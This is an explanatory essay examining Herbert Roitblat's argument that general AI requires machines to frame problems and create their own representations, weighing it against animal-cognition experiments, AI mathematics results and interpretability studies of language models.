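# Herbert Roitblat on what general artificial intelligence would require

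## What does Herbert Roitblat mean by general intelligence?

Herbert Roitblat is a cognitive scientist and data scientist who writes about what a machine would need to have general intelligence like a person's. He has a bachelor's degree from Reed College and a doctorate in psychology from the University of California, Berkeley, and he studied animal cognition as a professor of psychology at the University of Hawaii. In *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding* (2024), he traces his interest in machines and meaning to the later 1980s, when he noticed that his dictionary gave 82 definitions of the word "strike". He later moved into document search. According to *Lecturer Bios* from NACLE, which trains lawyers, he co-founded DolphinSearch and then OrcaTec, and holds four patents on searching by concept. In January 2010, he and two co-authors published a study comparing computers with human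 reviewers at sorting legal documents. OrcaTec merged with a software firm, Strategic Data Retention, the same year (OrcaTec, 2010). Roitblat was principal data scientist at Mimecast, an email security company, when MIT Press published his book *Algorithms Are Not Enough* on October 13, 2020.

In the book and in later papers, he argues that AI research has produced excellent solvers of particular problems but no general intelligence. The strength of that argument depends on his definition, which he gives most directly in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025). He takes it from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, who predicted in a keynote speech published in 1958 that machines would before long handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied." Roitblat turns their forecast into a standard.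 For him, a generally intelligent machine covers that whole range and does the whole job on each problem. It notices that there is a problem, works out what would count as a solution and which steps might lead there, finds a solution and checks it. It need not do this the way a person would.

Building AI is itself one of the intellectual problems people have worked on. They had to figure out how to make a computer play chess or learn from text, so a general intelligence would have to be able to figure out such things too. Much of Roitblat's case against current systems follows from this requirement.

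Roitblat measures a system's range by the types of problem it can solve. He points out that a pocket calculator can solve a nearly unlimited number of problems, but nobody thinks it is generally intelligent, because the problems are all of one type. A general system would have to deal with well-structured, ill-structured, formal, underdetermined and fuzzy problems, among others. In the book, Roitblat borrows an image from the Greek poet Archilochus, whose fox knows many things while his hedgehog knows one big thing. He says AI researchers have been building hedgehogs, and that combining hedgehogs does not make a fox. He gives no rule for telling one type of problem from another, and his types overlap (chess is both well-structured and formal), so two people could agree about everything a machine can do and still disagree about how many types it covers.

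Roitblat also does not accept correct answers as proof of general intelligence. In the 2024 essay he imagines two people who pass the bar exam, one by memorizing the answers and one by studying. They give the same answers, but only the one who studied knows any law. This is in slight tension with his view that machines may solve problems in their own way. The two views are compatible if the method matters because it affects how well someone can handle new problems, since memorized answers fail when the questions change. But then a machine that kept solving new types of problem would presumably have to count as general, however it worked.

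### Three types of problem

Roitblat takes his definition of a well-structured problem from a 1973 paper by Simon. Such a problem has a definite test for a solution, a set of permitted moves, and a problem space, which contains the starting state, the goal and every state in between. Solving it means finding a path of moves from the start to the goal, so Roitblat calls these "path problems" in the book. He argues that AI has so far solved no other type.

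Chess fits the definition closely. The rules fix the legal moves, checkmate is an unmistakable test of whether a player has won, and both players can see the whole position. The physical pieces make no difference, so two computers can play a full game using only symbols. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that winning at chess would take general intelligence, but the programs that eventually won used a narrower method. They treated the current position as the root of a tree, with a branch for each legal move, further branches for each possible reply, and so on. They chose a move by searching the branches for one that led to a good position even if the opponent answered well.

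Roitblat is interested in where the tree came from. It is a representation, the form that a problem takes inside the machine, and it determines which solutions the machine can reach. He credits it to a person, perhaps the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in 1946 or the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1950. He argues that expert play by a computer was practically impossible until someone devised the tree, after which it needed better search algorithms and enough computing power.

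An ill-structured problem lacks a fixed set of states or moves, or a clear test for success. Roitblat's example is climate change, including the flooding of Venice. Engineers could raise the city or put barriers across the entrance to the lagoon, or people could try to reduce carbon in the atmosphere, either by emitting less or by removing it. Each approach defines a different problem with its own moves, so a major part of the work is deciding how to frame the problem. Even after years of effort, nobody can say for certain that an approach succeeded. Roitblat concedes that problems of this size may be too much to ask of any machine, but ordinary people deal with smaller ones of the same type every day, and he thinks a general intelligence should manage those.

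An insight problem becomes easy once the solver finds a different way to represent it, but solvers show little progress before then. The familiar examples are puzzles, such as whether dominoes can cover a checkerboard with two corners removed, but Roitblat also finds one in the history of AI. Researchers knew how to train a neural network with a single layer of adjustable connections. They also knew that networks with several layers could solve harder problems, but not how to train them. Backpropagation solved this problem. It estimates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts each one in proportion. This is not an ideal example of sudden insight because, as Roitblat notes, several people arrived at the method over a number of years.

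An open problem can become a well-structured one. Getting a machine to play chess well was an open problem until someone represented the game as a tree of possible moves. In Roitblat's view, this conversion is the hard part, and so far people have nearly always done it.

### What people supply

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos summed up machine learning in 2012 with a formula:

*learning = representation + evaluation + optimization*

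Representation here is the form a model can take, evaluation is the score that separates good models from bad ones, and optimization is the search for a model that scores well. Roitblat claims that people provide the representation and the evaluation.

Take a program that learns to forecast rain. Its designers decide that humidity and temperature go in and that a probability of rain comes out. They choose a family of formulas to connect the two, with adjustable numbers, or parameters, which mathematicians often write together as θ. They also choose a measure of error, L(θ), which compares the forecasts with the weather that followed. The machine then repeats a single step:

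*new θ = θ − η × ∇L(θ)*

The gradient, ∇L(θ), shows how the error would change with a small change in each parameter. The machine moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and η sets how far. This is gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters. It can make the forecasts much better, but it cannot add air pressure to the inputs or revise the measure of error in case farmers care more about frost, because each step changes only the parameters.

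Roitblat extends the analysis to generative AI, the models that produce text and images, by listing 17 human contributions. They fall roughly into four groups.

| Where it comes in | What people supply |
|---|---|
| Data | Training data; the representation of words as tokens (short pieces of text) and vectors (rows of numbers) |
| Network | Number of layers; types of layers; connection patterns; activation functions, which set how each unit responds; number of attention heads, which relate parts of a text to one another; context size, or how much text the model takes in at once |
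| Training | The training task; the regimen for each layer; the optimization method; the measures and criteria of progress; human feedback; the rules for changing parameters in response to that feedback |
| Use | The selection of problems; the prompt; temperature, which controls how random the output is, and similar settings |

Against these 17 he sets one contribution by the machine, parameter adjustment through gradient descent.

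Roitblat uses the term "anthropogenic debt" for the parts of AI problem solving that people still supply, such as the representation and the goal. He calls it a debt because a machine would have to take over these parts before it met his definition of general intelligence. He compares crediting today's models with intelligence to crediting someone with running a marathon when they drove most of it and walked the last few feet.

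The score of 17 to 1 should not carry much weight, because the list counts very unequal items as one each. "Training data" may be most of what people have ever written, while "number of attention heads" is a single number. The machine's one entry covers setting billions of parameters, which hold everything the model has learned from its data. The list also blurs the formula a little, since people choose the optimization method too. The firmer claim is that people and machines made different kinds of contribution. When Roitblat wrote, people chose the task, the form of the data and the measure of success, and the machine worked within those choices.

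Roitblat uses the example of the Bongard problems, a set of visual puzzles from a 1970 book on pattern recognition. Each puzzle shows six drawings that share some feature and six that lack it, and the solver has to name the feature. In 2018 a developer named Kharagorgiev tackled them with a neural network, which he first trained on a million images made from 24 basic drawing units. He then showed the network five drawings from each side of a puzzle and had it pick which of two further drawings belonged with the left-hand group. The network did passably, but it never had to name a feature because Kharagorgiev had turned an open question into a choice between two pictures.

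Another of Roitblat's examples is weaker. A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues compared a language model's diagnoses with those of physicians, some of whom could use a language model themselves. The researchers had spent a long time refining the prompt for the model working alone, while the physicians, who had no training in writing prompts, wrote theirs in minutes. Roitblat concludes that the prompt explains the difference between the groups, and that the prompt writer supplied the extra intelligence. The prompt may well explain why the model did better alone than when physicians used it. But the prompt did not contain the diagnoses, and when an expert answers a skilled questioner, the expert usually gets the credit for the answer.

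### From the book to the 2025 paper

The term and the itemized list come from the 2025 paper, but most of the idea was already in the book. TechTalks' *Why AI can't solve unknown problems*, a 2021 review that includes an interview, quotes the book at length. In the book, Roitblat describes machine learning as three sets of numbers, one each for the inputs, the outputs and the model, and he calls the designer's choice of representation perhaps the most crucial part. For general intelligence, he writes, "computers will need the capability to define and structure their own problems." He told TechTalks by email that nobody yet had a method for generating the representations, the goals and the optimizations.

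In the book, Roitblat also rejects the common description of deep networks, those with many layers, as learning their own representations. He argues that a network's structure determines which representations it can derive. The structure does set limits, but within them the training data determine which representations the network ends up with, often ones its designers did not foresee. His conclusion therefore depends on the further claim that setting the limits is the difficult part. The chess tree supports this claim, but it is less clear whether it holds equally for a network that can represent a very wide range of things.

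This line of criticism predates Roitblat's book. In *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning*, Lachter and Bever (1988) examined neural networks that seemed to acquire language without rules. They found that the designers had built rule-based representations into some of the networks, and that others contained arbitrary devices that mimicked the effect of rules. They called this built-in help TRICS, short for "the representations it crucially supposes". Roitblat was almost certainly drawing on them when he titled his ninth chapter "Intelligent hacks and TRICS". He cites them again in 2025, but in discussing the dispute over whether learned associations can explain behavior that seems to involve concepts.

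Roitblat's charge is much broader than Lachter and Bever's. They could point to linguistic structure that somebody had put into a particular model. Nobody writes a grammar into a modern language model, so Roitblat has to look for the human contribution in the tokens, the layout of the network and the training task, where it shapes the result far less directly.

Still, Roitblat thinks general intelligence may be achievable. It would require inventions and discoveries that nobody has made yet. According to its library abstract, his 2020 book offers a roadmap. Five years later, he says he has no full theory but lists some things one would need: an account of what happens between input and behavior, including concepts that are separate from words and work rather like theories; methods for problems that adjusting parameters cannot solve; and a way to clear the debt. He objects to Ben Goertzel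 and Cassio Pennachin's definition of intelligence as the maximization of "a certain quantity" because it leaves open who chooses the quantity. He considers creating general intelligence an ill-structured problem itself, with no agreed set of moves and no way to tell how much remains to be done. He therefore gives no date, and he allows that progress could seem to stall until some discovery leaves only a small step to take. He thinks current models are too basic and too dependent on people to cause a catastrophe, and that the foreseeable danger comes from their stupidity and from human misuse and credulity.

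## How could a machine frame new problems and create its own representations?

Roitblat wants machines to take over the work that people now do before training starts. In a passage of his book that TechTalks quotes, he writes that intelligent people can recognize that a problem exists, define it and represent it, and that they notice when they lack knowledge and look for it. His 2025 paper adds the need to work out what would count as a solution and to check for it, and his account of insight problems adds the need to abandon a representation that isn't working.

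The story of Archimedes and the crown covers most of these steps. In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, an article adapted from the book, Roitblat tells how King Hiero II of Syracuse suspected that a crown he had commissioned did not contain all the gold it should. Archimedes knew that silver is less dense than gold, so he could answer the question from the crown's weight and volume. But the crown had an irregular shape, and he could not measure its volume by the usual methods. Then he noticed at the baths that his body displaced more water the deeper he sank, and realized that he could measure the crown's volume the same way, which made the problem easy to solve.

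The king noticed the problem, and Archimedes defined it and changed its representation. Nobody thinks less of Archimedes for not noticing it himself. People often divide the five steps among themselves, which makes it harder to say how much a machine should have to do alone.

Roitblat thinks that insight problems are difficult because the obvious representation is the wrong one. If a drawer holds five black socks for every four brown ones, how many must you take out to be certain of a matching pair? The answer is three, because any three socks in two colors must include two of the same color. Many educated people instead try to work out a sample size from the ratio, which is irrelevant. In a puzzle studied by the psychologist Norman Maier in 1931, two strings hang from a ceiling too far apart for one person to reach both. The room also contains a table, a wrench, a screwdriver and a lighter.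 The solution is to tie a tool to one string and set it swinging, which requires thinking of the tool as a weight.

Gradient descent is poorly suited to such problems because it needs a sign of progress at every step. Roitblat uses an analogy from Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, who in 1990 described someone searching a huge dark room for a diamond. The person can grope around on the floor or look for a light switch. Roitblat says that AI models can do either, but cannot change from one to the other unless their designers have built in both.

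### The mutilated checkerboard

Roitblat's main example is a puzzle about a damaged checkerboard. The full board has 64 squares, 32 red and 32 black, and 32 dominoes can cover it if each one covers two adjacent squares. The damaged board is missing two opposite corners. Getting from one corner to the other takes 14 steps, seven across and seven down, and the color changes at every step, so the two missing squares are the same color. If both are red, 32 black squares and 30 red ones remain. The problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes can cover these 62 squares.

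The number of dominoes seems right, since 31 dominoes cover 62 squares. One way to find out whether they fit is to try arrangements one by one. Roitblat notes that there are over 12 million ways to cover even the full board, so this is not practical for a person. A fast computer might manage it, but it would have to start again for a larger board.

The other way is to count colors. Adjacent squares always have different colors, so each domino covers one red square and one black one:

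*31 dominoes cover 31 black squares and 31 red squares*

*the board has 32 black squares and 30 red squares*

No arrangement can work. The same argument applies to larger boards, and mathematicians use versions of it on many other tiling problems. The colors don't affect the answer, since whether the dominoes fit would be the same on a plain white board. The solver has to realize that the colors are useful.

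Roitblat cites Heule, Kiesl and Biere's *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (2019) for this puzzle, but their results complicate his example. They turned the board into a logical formula with a true-or-false variable for each place where a domino could go and a rule that exactly one domino must cover each square. The formula contains no colors. They then used a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Boards like these are notoriously hard for such programs, and at a 2018 competition, no solver could finish a board with 20 squares on a side within 5,000 seconds.

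Heule and colleagues got around this with a different short argument. Two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other, fill a two-by-two block that two vertical dominoes could also fill. If a complete covering existed with the horizontal pair, another would exist with the vertical pair, so the solver can ignore every arrangement that contains the horizontal pair. Similar reasoning excludes a horizontal domino resting on two vertical ones, because the horizontal one could go underneath instead. Excluding both patterns leaves so few arrangements that an ordinary solver can rule them out. With this method, the researchers produced a proof for a board with 50 squares on a side in about a second.

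The researchers found the argument while studying proofs from one of their own programs. The program was not especially good at checkerboards, but a few of its steps were strikingly short. The researchers wrote a tool to apply those steps systematically. They concluded that computers should have the means to find their own short arguments and need not simulate human thinking.

This is hard to reconcile with Roitblat's claim that all attempts at an insight problem fail until the solver finds the right structure. The new argument avoids brute force while keeping the original representation, and the useful steps first appeared in a program's output. But people designed the logical system that allows such steps and recognized which ones were worth keeping, so it is unclear whether the insight came from them or from the program.

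### Where do the possible solutions come from?

More broadly, Roitblat complains that people always define the space a machine searches, even when the machine is a deep network that supposedly learns its own representations. In 2021 TechTalks discussed this concern alongside two proposals for improving deep networks. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted networks to learn high-level representations without built-in symbols. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, wanted them to learn without labeled data, by exploring the world as a child does. Roitblat thought both ideas would produce more powerful problem solvers, but that these would still be "navigating within a pre-structured space" whose origin neither idea explained.

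A network's architecture limits what it can represent, just as the brain's architecture presumably limits what people can think. Such a limit is a serious objection only if it leaves too little room for new ideas.

Roitblat also uses "representation" for two different things. One is the form of the data inside a machine, such as the vectors that a language model uses for words. The other is a way of setting up a problem, such as the chess tree. Designers decide that a language model will turn words into vectors, but that choice does not determine which ways of setting up a problem the model can describe. It can write out a chess tree, or a definition that nobody has used before, with the same tokens it uses for everything else.

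His most detailed argument about the search space is a reply to *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. They proposed that maximizing reward could produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. Their proposed method was reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Roitblat calls the proposal circular because it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence by the pursuit of reward. He compares this to a character in Molière who explains opium's effect by saying it has a sleep-inducing property.

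The charge of circularity seems too strong. Silver and his co-authors also predicted what would happen if someone trained a system on reward in a rich enough environment. That prediction could be false, however they define intelligence.

Roitblat's other, better objection is that reward can only select among actions, so something else has to supply them. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. Mutation and the recombination of two parents' genes supply the variety in evolution, but Roitblat argues that designers supply it in AI. He thinks the behaviorists, who tried to explain behavior through reward, missed something similar in their own experiments. They trained pigeons to peck an illuminated key for grain, and researchers discovered only many years later that pigeons would peck such a key in a dark box without any reward.

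Roitblat made the same point about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games by playing against itself. Its developers said it started from a blank slate, with no human knowledge of the particular games. But they had given it the rules, a tree of possible moves and a method for searching the tree. They had also chosen its input, a board position, and its output, a probability for each move. It never had to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that throwing the board on the floor is not a legal move. Roitblat saw no evidence that it could learn a different kind of board game, such as Monopoly.

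This argument works well against AlphaZero, because people fixed all its possible moves in advance. It works less well against a language model, even one trained with reinforcement learning. The model's basic actions, its tokens, are also fixed, but it can combine them into texts that nobody has written. Evolution is also a problem for the argument. By Roitblat's own account, evolution selects among copying errors and recombined genes, and it still produced people who can frame problems, although it took a very long time.

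Roitblat specifies what a machine should achieve, but offers little in place of reward as a way to achieve it. In the 2025 paper he says there is no known method for finding a useful new representation, and suggests only that one might have "to do with analogies and resonance," without explaining how either would work. He also acknowledges that psychologists know relatively little about how people solve insight problems, partly because people have trouble describing the steps they took.

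### Insight problems with no known answer

In the February 2025 paper, Roitblat wrote that generative models could reproduce the answers to known insight problems because people had described them on the web, but could not solve one with no known answer. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this claim, since a model cannot have memorized a proof that nobody has found.

The claim held for a little over a year, until OpenAI announced on May 20, 2026, that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant area of mathematics. Human mathematicians improved on it within weeks.

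On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is extremely hard to find an approximate answer even slightly better than a standard method can provide. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) published the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years. She wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code." A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a test can detect errors. Researchers already had the long code and the short code, but the proof used neither. Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and still suspected that there might be a proof with a more natural code.

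This is very close to what Roitblat asks for in an insight problem. The answer did not already exist, and the solver found it using a construction that experts had not thought of. The proof also has a certificate in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments.

It was one of many such cases. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. In early December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months.

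The October results suggest that the model did not rely on brute force, such as trying every arrangement of dominoes. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they estimate very roughly cost $100 to $1,000. Only 21 percent were counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by checking many cases. Most of the others were general proofs, which often have to cover infinitely many cases. The model failed on most of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, but its successes matter more for assessing Roitblat's claim that models could not solve such problems at all.

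Some of the creativity came from people. A favorite trick of the mathematician Roman Sauer is to replace a manifold, a generalized kind of surface, with an object from another field, ergodic theory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' comments, he says he found this trick in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that had almost nothing in common. He still called the solutions "deeply creative." Applying a known idea to a distant problem is a form of analogy, so Roitblat may have been right about how machines would solve insight problems, even though he was wrong about whether current methods could solve them.

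Roitblat could respond that a proof is a path problem because it starts from axioms, proceeds by permitted steps and has a definite test for success. But the checkerboard puzzle, his example of insight, also fits that description. A proof checker can confirm each step of an argument, but it cannot measure how close a failed approach came to working.

A stronger defense is that people did the early steps. Mathematicians noticed these problems and stated them precisely, and they had already agreed on what counts as a proof. Aaronson himself says that the people now in the same position as his wife are those who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems." It is also unclear how much help the models had. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the 372 results, and Roitblat counts the prompt as a human contribution. The mathematics is good evidence that machines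 can find new representations, but very little evidence about whether they can find or define problems.

### When the goal is less clear

ARC-AGI, a benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, comes a little closer to testing those earlier steps. It consists of puzzles made from colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI announced a breakthrough on the benchmark shortly before Roitblat wrote his 2025 paper.

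Roitblat was unimpressed, because a model could succeed without reasoning. He imagines a company that generates all the grid patterns that fit the benchmark's constraints and pays people to label each one with the rules it could illustrate. The model would then only report what the labelers had decided. This is possible in principle, but he gives no evidence that anyone did it, and the number of possible grids makes it unlikely. A grid can have 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colors for each cell, which allows 10⁹⁰⁰ different grids of that size alone. The constraints would rule out most of them, but people could probably label only a tiny sample of the rest, and the model would still have to generalize from that sample.

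A more recent version, ARC-AGI-3, does not state the goal, so the solver has to work out what counts as success. This is closer to Roitblat's requirement, but the solver is still discovering a goal that the designers chose, which is a step short of setting a worthwhile goal where none exists.

AI research would be a more direct test, because Roitblat lists training methods among the human contributions and cites backpropagation as an example of insight. A model would pass if it noticed a weakness in current methods and invented a better one, without people having set the problem.

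## What do human and animal minds suggest about common sense and understanding?

Setting a worthwhile goal takes some knowledge of how the world works, and people acquire much of that knowledge quickly and carelessly. Roitblat regards this carelessness as part of intelligence. A small child who gets cotton candy on her first trip to the zoo will expect it on every later trip. This is a hasty generalization, the same fallacy that leads people to form ethnic prejudices from a few encounters. But it lets her learn from a single case, while most machine learning systems need huge numbers of examples.

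The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast, automatic thinking, such as noticing that a person in a picture is angry, from slow, deliberate thinking, such as multiplying 17 by 32. Roitblat suspects the two are ends of a continuum. He thinks AI researchers have concentrated on the deliberate kind, and that the automatic kind may matter just as much and be harder to build. He expected computers to lag behind people for some time on problems that need creativity or common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing.

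Roitblat calls such departures from logic essential features of human thought, but some of his examples support this better than others. Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatments for a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When people were told that one treatment would save 200, 72 percent chose it. When they were told that 400 would die under it, only 22 percent did, although the outcome was the same. Roitblat explains how hasty generalization is useful, but he identifies no benefit in being swayed by wording. A machine could presumably do without this tendency, since he does not require machines to copy human methods.

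Language models also make the contrast with the child less clear, because they can pick up a pattern from one or two examples in a prompt. Roitblat replies that this works only because people found a way to turn many different problems into the single problem of paraphrasing training text. But the child also starts with prior knowledge, including a good deal about outings and treats.

### Concepts that work like theories

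In his 2024 essay, Roitblat starts from the philosopher John Locke's view that words are signs for ideas. A speaker chooses words for an idea, and the listener understands if she recovers roughly the same idea. A doctor can write that a patient "is feverish" or "has a temperature of 104" and mean much the same thing. People also know what they want to say when a word is on the tip of their tongue. Both examples suggest that ideas are separate from words.

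Roitblat concludes that concepts resemble folk theories, the informal explanations people construct for the world around them. A concept can't just be a record of how things look, because a wax apple looks like a real one, yet nobody who knows it is wax wants to eat it. Chess, solitaire and tag are also all games, though they have no visible feature in common. A theory-like concept explains and predicts, remains separate from words, and can change with new evidence. The child's concept of a zoo leads her to expect cotton candy, and she would presumably revise it after a visit without any.

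Roitblat wants researchers to study seven properties of such concepts. A machine would need to represent objects, including the fact that they still exist when out of sight, as well as causes and the physics of motion. It would need entailment, so that it could infer who the ninth chancellor is from "Schroeder is the ninth chancellor". Its judgments of similarity would have to change with context, and its categories would need typical and less typical members, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The last property, representing meaning rather than patterns of tokens, restates the whole problem.

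Roitblat leaves open how a machine would acquire these concepts and whether it would need a body, but he holds that it would not need consciousness. He warns against using the list as a test, because a model might have all seven properties and still not understand anything. The warning is reasonable, but it means he never says what evidence would be enough to show that a model understands.

### The comparison with behaviorism

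Roitblat's doubts about language models come largely from the history of his field. From the 1920s to the 1960s, behaviorists left thoughts out of their explanations and argued that reward strengthens the link between a stimulus and a response. B. F. Skinner extended this to language in 1957. In his account, someone who hears a symphony says "Mozart" because people have rewarded that response before.

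Roitblat thinks Skinner's theory is wrong about people but fits language models. The preceding text is the stimulus and the next word is the response, and training makes the right response more likely. In *Language Models Not Artificial General Intelligence*, Roitblat writes that these models seem to perform many tasks but only perform one, predicting the next word. He argues that if word probabilities are enough to explain the results, Occam's razor rules out assuming that the models think.

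He sharpens the point with a distinction that Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl drew in 1948. An intervening variable summarizes observations, while a hypothetical construct is something that researchers believe exists but have not observed. Electrical resistance is an intervening variable. If 10 volts drive a current of 2 amps through a wire, Ohm's law gives its resistance:

*R = V / I = 10 / 2 = 5 ohms*

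This number helps predict what will happen at other voltages, but it cannot explain the voltage drop because the drop is part of its definition. Electrons, which were a hypothetical construct, can explain it. Materials differ in how many of their electrons are free to move, so some resist a current more than others. Electrons also help explain why light shining on certain materials produces a current, which the definition of resistance does not cover.

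Roitblat argues that AI researchers often confuse an ability with the test scores used to measure it. If "reasoning" just means a high score on reasoning tests, then reasoning cannot explain the score. He makes the same objection to the theory that a word's meaning is the set of contexts in which it appears. Suppose a model had seen only two sentences about a team that struggled for three quarters, one ending in "won" and the other in "lost". The two words would mean the same thing under that theory. He concedes that a large collection of text would offer more contexts to tell them apart.

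Roitblat's argument depends on the claim that we know exactly how language models work, unlike human minds. Engineers know how they trained a model, but that is different from knowing what it learned. Animal experiments illustrate the difference. Grant and Kelly, in *Anticipation and Short-Term Retention in Pigeons*, describe studies in which rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then made the sugar unpleasant, for example by making the rats ill after they ate it. When the rats could press the lever again, they were reluctant, even though nothing bad had ever followed a press. If they had learned only a habit of pressing, they would have kept pressing. Although the experimenters had used only rewards to teach them to press, the rats had learned what the lever produced.

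The behaviorists went wrong partly by assuming that a simple training method could produce only simple contents. Roitblat risks making the same assumption about language models.

### What errors can reveal

Good performance does not settle the matter either, and Roitblat's case is stronger here. One of his examples is WinoGrande, a 2019 benchmark of common-sense questions that developed from the earlier Winograd Schema Challenge. In a typical question, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Common sense suggests that "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators.

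Roitblat points out that a model might get both right without any common sense if the word "fear" tends to occur near "councilmen" and "advocated" near "demonstrators". At least ten models had scored above 85 percent, but the scores did not show how they did it. Concluding that they used common sense would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If Mickey stole the cookies, the jar will be empty, but an empty jar does not prove that Mickey stole them.

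Success can still be evidence, to the extent that it would be unlikely under other explanations. The empty jar is stronger evidence that Mickey emptied it if no one else was in the house. But Roitblat is right that interpreting a test score requires some knowledge of the alternative explanations.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), give a neat example of the same problem. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and is right 83 percent of the time. The other calculates it:

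*distance = ½ × g × time²*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, so this program is right only 76 percent of the time. Someone who judges understanding by ability would prefer the table, while someone who judges it by what is inside the system would prefer the formula. Chen and colleagues do not choose between these views, but Roitblat clearly holds the second.

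Roitblat thinks mistakes are more informative than successes, because a mind is more likely to confuse things that it represents in similar ways. In 1964 the psychologist R. Conrad showed people written letters and found that they misremembered B as V, which sounds similar, more often than as R, which looks similar. This suggests that they had stored the letters' sounds.

In 1980 Roitblat adapted this method for pigeons. According to Grant and Kelly, he showed two birds an orange, red or blue light, waited 0.25 to 5.6 seconds, and then offered them three lines to peck. The correct line was nearly vertical after orange, horizontal after red and vertical after blue. If a bird had been remembering the color, it would tend to confuse orange with red, so its mistakes after orange would usually be pecks at the horizontal line. If it had been remembering the line it was about to choose, it would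 tend to confuse nearly vertical with vertical and peck the vertical line instead.

As the delay grew, confusion between similar lines increased faster than confusion between similar colors. The birds seemed to be remembering what to do next instead of what they had seen. A third bird, which saw lines first and then chose among colors, showed no statistically significant effect. Grant and Kelly therefore advise caution about such a small experiment.

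Later work suggests that whether pigeons remember what they have seen or the choice they are about to make depends on the task. *Coding of stimuli by animals* (Zentall, 2010) reviews an experiment in which pigeons' memory faded slowly if they had first seen colors and quickly if they had first seen lines, whatever they had to choose afterward. Those birds were apparently remembering what they had seen. In another experiment, pigeons seemed to switch to remembering the upcoming choice when the things they had seen were hard to tell apart. Roitblat's conclusion about pigeons was probably too simple, but his method was good because the two explanations predicted different mistakes.

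He and his colleagues used a similar method with a dolphin named Toby. In *Acoustic features of objects matched by an echolocating bottlenose dolphin* (DeLong, Au and colleagues, 2006), they hid hardware-store objects behind black plastic that let sound through. Toby examined one object with his sonar and then had to find its match among three. He did better than chance on seven of nine sets of objects, and in each of the seven he confused one pair more than the others. The researchers measured the objects' echoes and found that no single feature explained these confusions, so they concluded that Toby used several features and combined echoes from different angles.

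Roitblat applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT in his 2024 essay. He asked it whether a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead weighs more. It answered that they weigh the same, then added that a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds. A Google search found nearly 6,000 results for the familiar riddle about a pound of each, but only one for his version, and that one was posted after the model was trained. He concluded that the riddle's wording, not its meaning, had controlled the answer.

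That is probably what happened, but people make similar mistakes. Roitblat discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, although the answer is 5, but nobody concludes that they have no concept of price. The feathers error shows that a familiar pattern can override whatever else a model has learned, but it doesn't show that the model had learned nothing else relevant. Current chatbots normally get the feathers question right, but by Roitblat's own argument this proves little, since his essay put the question online.

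### Looking inside language models

Roitblat could only infer what his pigeons had stored, but researchers can directly observe and change a language model's internal activity. They can therefore test his claim that these models represent only the statistical relationships among tokens.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of it from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They then traced how these features influenced one another as the model answered a question.

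In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It could have memorized a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled that state's capital. The researchers found features for Texas, although neither the prompt nor the answer names the state. They then suppressed these features in the original model and activated features for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

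Lindsey and colleagues also found something like the forward-looking memory that Roitblat attributed to his pigeons. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the next line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model was less likely to end the line with those words. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

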